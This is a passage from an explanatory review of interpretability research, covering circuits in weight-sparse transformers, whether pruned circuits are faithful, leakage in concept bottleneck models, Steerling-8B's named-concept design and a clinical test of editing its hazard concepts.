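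The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses 9. The other 32 must either affect other tasks or have no effect, so the diagram fully describes how the network does this task but not everything its components do. Gao and colleagues also checked some nodes on ordinary code. Channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero outside strings, but they chose this example for its clarity, and not every node is as clear.

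Treating the query as constant is also a simplification. Forcing it to be constant on all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Both increases are tiny because few tokens close strings, but the simplification still loses about 18% of what the output contributes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested lists. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. If this is right, the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The complete model did close nested lists wrongly when they were long, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched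 bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model. These are good tests because their inputs were not used to find the circuit.

This second circuit is much harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the simplified description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, but their checks suggest it did not here.

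### Circuit size and computing cost

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Part of this difference arises because circuit size is measured by counting edges. If 10 nodes feed 10 others, a dense network has 100 edges between them because no weight is zero, while a sparse network might have 15.

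Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted them in two-layer models trained on short stories. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Sparse weights therefore seem to shrink circuits, but the factor of 16 depends on the measure and the tasks.

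If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could make circuits smaller and predictions better by widening the network without adding non-zero weights, which allows the same number of connections to be placed in more possible positions. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

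The main drawback of sparse models is that they need much more computation, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion of other kinds. Training also has to compute an update for every weight, including those it is about to set to zero, to determine which to keep.

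Better software could recover some of this loss. But they argue that even chips designed for sparse networks could not make them as efficient as dense networks, because the wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space. They conclude that their method is unlikely ever to produce a model as capable as the best dense models.

Size is a separate obstacle. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao's team hopes to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Even if they succeed, the circuits for complex behaviour would be very large, and some behaviour may have no simple description.

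To partly avoid this drawback, they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense model that was already trained, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two before every block. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The quote result suggests that the two models represent quote type in related ways, but it does not show that the dense model uses the same circuit to compute it.

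### Whether pruned circuits are faithful

A small circuit with a low loss is faithful only if it works the way the complete network does. The search for nodes could instead build a new mechanism from parts that the network uses for something else. To address this, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit's nodes from the network, which severely damaged its performance. This shows that the nodes matter, but they could still play a different role in the complete network than in the circuit.

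Drori found evidence that this happens. One task was to complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and similar sentences about girls or women with "she". Drori then changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the size of a circuit is informative, but a low loss alone is weak evidence that the circuit existed before the search.

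In the ordinary version of this task, the complete model attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit attends equally to every token and succeeds because the nodes it keeps are active almost only on names. People who read the circuit would get a clear explanation of the pronoun but would miss the attention to the name, which is an important part of how the complete model chooses that pronoun.

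Pruning can also change what a node means, because removing other nodes changes its inputs. One node was positive on male names in the complete model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The most serious problem appeared on slightly different inputs. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always have different genders. A circuit can choose the pronoun by using the gender of the first name, or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time on same-gender sentences, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits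 used the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

Some of the circuits are small because normalisation scales weak activations up, as it does with softmax linear units. Pruning removes many nodes that each push slightly towards the right answer, and normalisation then amplifies the few that remain. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the complete model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling made circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it does not fully solve the problem.

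These results do not directly refute the published circuits. Drori fixed removed nodes at zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, and Drori thinks those circuits might have been more faithful. One commenter, apparently from the original team, praised the evidence about changing nodes but said that their own experiments had generally found smaller circuits with averages. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes that the complete model made on new inputs, which is the kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but takes no position on whether training with sparse weights is promising.

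Drori's worry came partly from earlier studies, in which similar searches found circuits that did well on vision tasks in networks with random weights. Another respondent compared this to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one happens to work as a screw, which would not show that real screws have no purpose. The respondent based the comparison on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large random networks contain small ones that train well, but withdrew the point after learning that those small networks receive further training, unlike the circuits in the earlier studies.

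A third reply suggested that pruning can miss nodes whose effects cancel out. Suppose three nodes add 1, 3 and −3 to the score of the right answer. Removing the last two together leaves the total at 1, so the first node looks like the whole circuit. Removing only the second lowers the total to −2, which shows that it matters. The reply therefore proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, with the goal of making the loss as high as possible. The adversary must remove the same nodes for every input in a batch, because otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

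In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to an already trained dense model with 67 million parameters. They split its weights into simple parts, which they train so that the model's output is preserved even when an adversary chooses which of the parts an input does not need to remove. This is much stricter than requiring the output to be preserved when all those parts are removed at once.

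The choice of replacement matters in ordinary models too. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces removed connections with values from an altered prompt. With averages instead, two circuits for the same task fell to 0.00 accuracy, while a third still scored 0.92. Anyone who claims that a circuit is faithful therefore has to specify what replaces the missing parts.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, a circuit must still work when researchers replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value the node takes on real text. In early tests, this was much harder to satisfy than replacing the activation with its average. Two activations that supposedly mean the same thing must also be interchangeable, which held for only some tasks. Drori suggests agreeing on a measure of faithfulness, changing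 the pruning method to satisfy it, and then comparing sparse and dense models again. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the sixteenfold reduction would remain for circuits the networks actually use.

### Reading single weights

People can avoid the problems with pruning by studying one weight at a time in the complete network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* for a sample of non-zero weights from the feedforward blocks of four models. They set each weight to zero and recorded how much each prediction changed. They then showed a language model the places where most of the change occurred, with eight tokens on either side. The language model wrote a short description and a rule in code, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". It did this 100 times for each weight, and they used the best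 rule as the weight's explanation.

To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and calculate the loss recovery, as described earlier for sets of components. Suppose the loss is 2.3400 for the intact model, 2.3410 without the weight, and 2.3401 with the weight active only where the rule applies. The rule then recovers 90% of the weight's effect. They repeat the calculation with the weight active only where the rule does not apply, and this recovery should be close to zero. A weight passes if recovery is at least 75% where the rule applies and at most 25% elsewhere. The rule may cover no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that covered every token would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

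A rule may fit only the text that the language model saw, so the rule is scored again on other text. The strictest test uses ten new samples, and the average score must pass the threshold and be reliably better than chance.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from OpenAI | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
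| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models score higher than the dense models on every test, and by a wider margin on stricter tests. Weights with larger effects are also easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the strictest test. The dense models have very few weights with effects that large. This could explain part of the gap, because small effects are hard to measure, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also score higher among weights with effects of similar size.

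The percentages depend heavily on the method. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed them by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking stayed the same. A conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The study is good evidence that sparse weights are easier to explain than dense ones, but most non-zero weights fail even the looser tests, so it does not support the abstract's title.

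Some of these failures may come from the rules instead of the weights. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit matters inside an open string. A rule that could use only the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but one that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. The rules cannot easily describe longer contexts or meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Other weights may have effects too small to measure, or no simple role at all, and the study does not show how many belong to each group.

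Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as interpretable, because they do nothing, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations. This is true but uninformative, because in a model where 99% of the weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest raises the explained share only from 99% to 99.15%. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says more directly that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

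Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the rule describes when the weight matters, not what it does. Individual weights can still show details that a neuron's activation does not. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Its input weights show that punctuation and verbs of thought, such as "believed", suppress it. But 66 of the neuron's 86 non-zero inputs had effects too small to analyse.

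If a quarter of high-impact weights can be reliably described, then in a circuit with nine such edges, about seven would have no reliable description. People would have to work out those edges by experiment. Gao and colleagues did this for three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took about a day.

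## Building in concepts that already have names

Circuits take a long time to work out partly because nobody knows beforehand what their neurons stand for. Dictionary atoms and Sparse CLIP's features have the same drawback, since a person or a language model names them only after training. Builders can instead choose named concepts first and train the network to use one component for each.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

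In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave this idea its current form, the concept bottleneck model. Every training example is labeled with the right answer, such as the species of a bird, and the concepts present, such as a hooked beak. A concept predictor estimates which concepts are present in the input, and a final classifier predicts the answer from those concepts alone. If the classifier is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of named concepts.

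*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways Koh and colleagues trained these models. In independent training, the classifier learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of a concept predictor that has already been trained. In joint training, the classifier and the concept predictor learn at the same time, so errors in the final answer also change how the network predicts the concepts.

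A predicted concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or a no. Leakage occurs when the number carries information that the concept's name does not mention. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose a network gives "sports" an activation of 0.9 for articles about women's sport and 0.8 for articles about men's. A reader would take both to mean that the article is probably about sport, but the classifier can tell the two kinds apart by comparing the activation with 0.85. A reader who corrects 0.8 to 1, because the article is certainly about sport, also changes the gender that the classifier infers.

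With independent training, the classifier can't learn such a code because it receives only true labels. Sequential training lets it use any extra information in the predictions, and joint training also rewards the concept predictor for putting that information there. Rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that binary concepts still leak, though less. For example, a network could mark borderline articles as sport only when they are about women.

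One measure of leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a vector. This fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more, although each score comes from a single training run. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, and a low score is reassuring only if the network needs its concepts.

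Leakage happens when the listed concepts are not enough to predict the answer, because the missing information then has to reach the output some other way. Some builders add an unlabelled side channel to carry it, like those mentioned earlier, but *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the contents of such channels are hard to interpret. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats the side channel as a direct route for leakage. Missing information is a severe problem for language models, because no list of concepts is enough to predict every next word.

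### A library of 33,732 concepts

The company Guide Labs applied the idea to language in Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters released in February 2026. Training it required concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. No suitable set existed, so Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, produced the labels with a system called Atlas.

They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically about 150 tokens long for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, describing its subject, purpose, tone and so on. For a passage on how to find a rare Pokémon, the tags included "gaming", "random-generation", "informational-guide" and "neutral". This produced about 14 million different tags.

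To turn tags into concepts, they converted each tag into a vector and grouped nearby vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that tags like "missing pet" and "missing dog" would share a cluster. They discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags Mistral rated too incoherent. Mistral then gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. They added short lists of tones, references to demographic groups and categories relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732.

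Finally, they trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the chunks and used it to label all 11 billion chunks of the training corpus. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%. However, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tried to correct the model's clinical errors by steering it, describes the whole library as medical.

Madsen and colleagues had Mistral rate how relevant each label was to its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a concept is moderately present and 2 means "minimal connection or only surface-level mention". The average was 3.62 for the tags, 3.50 for the concepts derived from them, and 2.94 for the smaller model's predictions. Mistral was rating tags it had written itself, which could inflate the scores, but people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did. The labels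 Steerling learned from are therefore usually related to the text, but often only loosely.

Most of the concepts are topics, which limits what they can explain. A topic such as football helps explain why the next word is "goalkeeper" rather than "violinist", but not why it is "of".

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling writes text by starting with a block of 64 blank tokens and repeatedly filling in the one it is most confident about until the block is complete. At each step, a 32-layer transformer produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, for every token. An ordinary language model would multiply $h$ by a list of output weights $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ to get a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

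Steerling has a concept module between the hidden state and the output weights. It splits $h$ into three parts and passes on their sum:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$$

The 33,732 known concepts come from Atlas. Each has a fixed vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which the model predicts from $h$. The model also has 101,196 unknown concepts, with vectors $U_j$ and activations $u_j$, whose meanings nobody specifies in advance. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts don't capture. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active on a token.

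Because the output step only multiplies and adds, the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

If a concept has an activation of 0.8 and the dot product of its vector with a token's output weights is 2.5, it contributes 2.0 to that token's logit. People can list these contributions for any token the model outputs and see which named concepts raised its logit.

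Every concept in the module has its own vector, so analysts don't have to recover the vectors after training. Madsen and colleagues write that this avoids superposition, but 134,928 vectors cannot all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, so some must overlap. The vectors for unknown concepts overlap most because the builders confined them to 256 dimensions to save memory. When vectors overlap, different combinations of concepts can give nearly the same sum, as with overlapping dictionary atoms. Confining the vectors to fewer dimensions also limits what the unknown concepts can represent. In a smaller model, it lowered the concepts' share of the logit from about 0.90 to 0.80, and the residual supplied the rest.

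### Four losses and the use of true labels

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts the blanked-out tokens from $\bar h$.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels from Atlas. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model first combines the activations of concept $c$ on the chunk's blanked-out tokens:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t})$$

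The combined activation is the probability that the concept appears at least once, if the activations on individual tokens are independent probabilities. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens combine to 0.78. But 100 activations of 0.02 combine to 0.87, so the model can match a label without locating the concept at any particular token. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a missing label as "unknown", not "negative", but the loss penalises activity on every unlabelled concept, including those the labelling model overlooked.

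Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is little evidence that the model detects concepts well, because a model that ignored the text could score almost as well. In Madsen and colleagues' test of the labelling model, a chunk had about eight labels out of a possible 33,732. At that rate, giving every concept the same small probability would produce a loss of about 0.0022. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This means that a labelled case scores higher than an unlabelled one 96.2% of the time. If this holds within a single chunk, about 1,300 unlabelled concepts would still score higher than a typical labelled one, although some of them may be present in the text.

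The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply what the labelled ones leave over:

$$\lVert \hat u-(h-\hat k^{\text{true}})\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat k^{\text{true}}$ is the sum of the vectors of the labelled concepts. If the known and unknown concepts together rebuild $h$ perfectly, the residual is zero.

The independence loss penalises correlations between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ to keep the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. It detects only linear relationships, so it can miss others, such as the one between a quantity and its square. It also adjusts only the unknown concepts, so it does not stop a known concept's activation from carrying extra information. The loss was 1.9 after pretraining, 1.5 after further training on 150 billion tokens, and 2.9 after instruction tuning, so the two groups of concepts overlap more in the instruction-tuned model.

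The language-modelling loss can encourage leakage, because extra information in the activations may improve predictions. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replace the predicted activations with the true labels before the model predicts a token, a technique called teacher forcing. These labels cannot carry extra information from the network, because they are zeros and ones that Atlas fixed beforehand. The researchers always make the replacement at the start of pretraining, then reduce it to half the time. In a smaller model, reducing it to zero during pretraining did not harm the text predictions. But the rating of how well the concepts' vectors match their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the replacement continued half the time.

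There are no true labels when people use the model, so it also has to learn to rely on its own predictions. Madsen and colleagues therefore reduced the replacement to zero over the last 150 billion tokens and left it off during instruction tuning. From then on, only the concept loss discourages leakage, and only weakly, because it averages over all 33,732 concepts. If the combined probability of a labelled concept falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss for that chunk rises by about 0.0000035. Even a tiny improvement in predicting text would outweigh this increase. The leakage measures developed for image classifiers could help to test whether leakage occurs in practice.

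### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how much the output changes when someone changes a variable, within a stated tolerance.
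3. **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the kind of change used in the test.
4. **Interpretation:** each variable's description is accurate.
5. **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

People can test how much an input word mattered to Steerling's output by replacing the word with a blank and seeing how the output changes. In a model trained without blanks, the change might come from the unfamiliar blank rather than the missing word. Steerling was trained with blanks throughout, which is meant to make the test valid.

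Leakage violates the interpretation condition but can leave the other conditions intact. In the "sports" example, the explanation may correctly predict the effect of changing the activation, even though the name omits gender.

Madsen and colleagues' conditions apply to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model. As in Sparse CLIP, the layers that compute the concepts are still an ordinary transformer.

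### Why the sum is always exact

Madsen and colleagues stress that the contributions add up to the logit without any approximation. This is true, but it follows from defining the residual as whatever is left, and it would hold for any set of concept vectors. Take a hidden state of two numbers, $h=(3,1)$, and output weights $W_y=(2,1)$, which give a logit of 7. Suppose that one unknown concept adds $(1,1)$ to the sum, and "sports" adds either a vector from training or an arbitrary one:

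| Vector added by "sports" | "Sports" contribution | Unknown contribution | Residual contribution | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary: (−5, 4) | −6 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

Both explanations are exact, although the second row attributes a contribution of −6 to a vector that has nothing to do with sport.

Madsen and colleagues point out that substituting the definition of the residual into the sum gives $\bar h=h$. In the finished model, the output weights therefore act on the original hidden state, and deleting the concept module would not change any prediction. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, also classes Steerling as a residual model after drawing its operations as a diagram.

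This makes nativeness and agreement easy to satisfy formally. The model computes the concept activations, but they cancel out before the output. Raising the activation of "sports" while keeping the residual fixed changes the logit exactly as the explanation predicts, but the effect disappears if the model recalculates the residual. The arbitrary vector in the example would also pass the test with the residual fixed.

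Ismail and colleagues' December 2025 design had no residual, so it had to rebuild the whole hidden state from concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted text clearly worse without the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. They kept the residual because they did not know how this loss in performance would grow in a larger model.

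The concepts matter to Steerling's predictions mainly because of residual dropout. During training, the builders randomly remove part of the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% afterwards. The model then predicts better if the concepts carry useful information. Dropout also breaks the cancellation during training, because $\bar h$ no longer equals $h$.

Guide Labs tested this by removing the residual from the trained model, which changed its scores on several benchmarks only slightly. This is much better evidence than the exact sum, because arbitrary concept vectors would probably have failed the test. The finding doesn't contradict the smaller model's result, because that model had to learn without a residual from the start. But neither dropout nor the removal test distinguishes known concepts from unknown ones. A model could do well on both by moving everything from the residual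 into the unknown concepts, while the known concepts contributed almost nothing.

### Coverage by named and unnamed concepts

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues calculate what they call concept contribution:

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

Suppose the known concepts contribute 1 to a logit, the unknown concepts 6 and the residual 1. Coverage is then $(1+6)/(1+6+1)=0.875$, but the known concepts contribute only $1/8$, or 0.125, of the logit.

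Steerling's average coverage is 0.876 after the last 150 billion tokens and 0.893 after instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues give only the combined figure for known and unknown concepts, so the named concepts could supply most of the logit or very little. The residual supplies about 12%, so Guide Labs is fair to call it a "small correction term" on the page for its software package, but the named concepts could supply just as little. Coverage also rose with training compute in the scaling experiments, but the unknown concepts could account for the entire increase.

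There are two reasons to expect the model's predictions to depend heavily on the unknown concepts. The named concepts are mostly topics, while predicting text also depends on grammar and spelling, and the reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply everything the labels leave out. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding thousands of unknown concepts that people can interpret, including concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. These discoveries are useful, but they required people to analyse the model after training, which a library of named concepts was meant to avoid.

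The formula can also give a high score when the concepts have no net effect on the output. If the known concepts contribute 5, the unknown concepts −5 and the residual 1, coverage is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the whole logit of 1 comes from the residual. The independence loss discourages the two groups from regularly cancelling each other, but it cannot prevent this on individual words. A concept that adds 5 to every token's logit also raises coverage, but it doesn't change any probability because only differences between logits affect the model's choice of word.

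Builders could avoid these problems by measuring loss recovery, described earlier, for the named concepts alone. They could then measure it for an equal number of arbitrary vectors, refitted to the same hidden states, to see how much of the recovery depends on the names.

### The naming study

Madsen and colleagues asked people whether the machine-written names made sense. For each concept in the study, they listed the words with the highest lift, which is a word's frequency in chunks labelled with the concept divided by its frequency in all chunks. For example, if "goalkeeper" makes up one in every 1,000 words in chunks about football and one in every 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

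In phase one, 9 annotators reviewed word lists for 100 concepts from across the library, without seeing the concepts' names. They named each list they saw and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. Annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%. Three annotators typically rated each list, and they all agreed on whether it was coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

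In phase two, 8 annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

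The annotators gave low scores to the names of other concepts, which shows that they were not simply approving anything plausible. Mistral's names also scored higher than human names, but that result is harder to interpret because people had to name each concept from the word list alone, sometimes without knowing the subject, while Mistral had seen 50 to 100 tags from each cluster. Still, Mistral's names fitted evidence that it had not used to write them, so the study gives good support to this way of naming clusters. The study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, so it leaves most of the individual names unchecked.

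More importantly, the study compares names with words in the data. The word lists depend only on the text and its labels, so the results would have been the same without training Steerling. They don't show whether the activation called "football" is high on text about football, or whether it also carries other information.

Another measure, known concept alignment, does examine the model. Mistral is given the tokens whose logits a concept's vector raises most, and it rates how well they match the concept's name and description. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 after the last 150 billion tokens of training, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 that they mostly do. Madsen and colleagues argue that the naming study supports using a language model as the judge, but that study did not compare Mistral's ratings with people's. They also say that training doesn't directly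 reward alignment. This is true of pretraining, where the rating had already reached 3.73, but a later loss for steering pushed the model's output towards words with high lift for a concept.

Alignment is based only on the tokens a vector promotes, so it misses those the vector suppresses. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The vector must normally make those words less likely, which is hard to guess from its name.

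Alignment also doesn't measure when a concept is active. The prediction tests described earlier could check this for Steerling's own activations. They should include passages with the same label but different activations, such as 0.8 and 0.9, because that difference could contain leaked information.

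## Testing whether people can predict and correct a model through its components

A good description of a component tells people when it is active. Someone accountable for a model's mistakes also needs to know how changing the component will affect the model's behavior, and whether that change can correct a mistake. People can test both by editing components and comparing the results with their predictions.

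### A test procedure

1. Write down what the edit should do before making it: which outputs should change, in which direction, by how much and on which inputs. The bracket circuit described earlier passed such a test, while many of the disputed sparse circuits did not.
2. Ablate the component on new inputs and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Also rerun the model with no edit, because a model that picks its words partly at random will change some answers anyway.
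3. Keep only the component, fix everything else at reference values, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.
4. Repeat both measurements with an equal number of random components. Ideally these should also be about as active as the originals, since removing components that are always off changes nothing.
5. Check behaviour that the edit should leave alone.
6. Show the explanation to one group of people and only the model's output to another. Compare how often each group predicts the model's answers on new inputs, and how often each repairs a wrong answer.

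Barez and colleagues define measures for most of these steps. If $M$ is the model's performance on some behaviour and $S$ is the set of components under test, then

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_{\text{without }S}}{M_{\text{intact}}},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_{\text{only }S}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

Specificity is the size of the change that ablating $S$ causes in the target behaviour, divided by the total size of the changes it causes in the target and a set of control behaviours. Explanation utility is the share of the model's answers that people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. Debugging utility is the share of errors that people fix with the explanation, minus the share they fix without it.

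Suppose a model classifies equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate emails with 80% accuracy, and three of its concepts describe pressure on the reader. Removing those concepts lowers accuracy to 60%, and lowers accuracy on two control tasks by 4 points and 1 point. Keeping only those concepts gives 72% accuracy on the emails. Removing three random concepts instead lowers email accuracy to 78% and control-task accuracy by 2 points and 1 point, and keeping only those three gives 52% on the emails.

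| | Pressure concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − 60/80 = 0.25 | 1 − 78/80 = 0.025 |
| Sufficiency | 72/80 = 0.90 | 52/80 = 0.65 |
| Specificity | 20/(20 + 4 + 1) = 0.80 | 2/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.40 |

A sufficiency of 0.65 is only slightly better than chance, since tossing a coin would give 50/80, or 0.625. For the same reason, necessity cannot exceed 0.375 here unless the damaged model does worse than chance. Specificity depends on which control tasks are chosen, and is always 1 if there are none.

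Explanation utility can mislead in a similar way. If people predict 85% of this model's answers with the explanation and 80% without it, the utility is 0.05. But anyone who can sort the emails perfectly could reach 80% by always predicting that the model is right. The test therefore needs many cases where the model is wrong.

### Editing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B

Sanjay Basu and colleagues tried to correct a language model through its built-in concepts in *Interpretability without actionability*, a clinical study from March 2026. They gave Steerling-8B, the model with 33,732 named concepts, 400 messages and notes about patients, and asked whether each contained a hazard that called for action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. A physician on the team wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, a US public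 insurance programme, and 12 of these contained hazards.

Without any edits, Steerling flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%), which is close to guessing.

For each case, Basu and colleagues used the other cases to select the 20 concepts whose average activation differed most between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. They then overwrote these concepts' activations at every token, either with a fixed value between 0 and 1 or with values typical of the caught hazards. The results below are for the 132 physician-written hazards. The last column is calculated from the other two.

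| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) | Hazards caught afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from caught hazards | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

All three edits reduced the number of hazards the model caught. The random concepts did slightly better than the hazard concepts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.84).

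The best fixed value was 0, which switches the hazard concepts off. If these concepts helped the model recognise hazards, switching them off should only have made it miss more, so a prediction made beforehand on that assumption would have been wrong. The concepts' activation was also low, averaging 0.053 on caught hazards and 0.051 on missed ones, yet removing it changed 42 of 132 answers.

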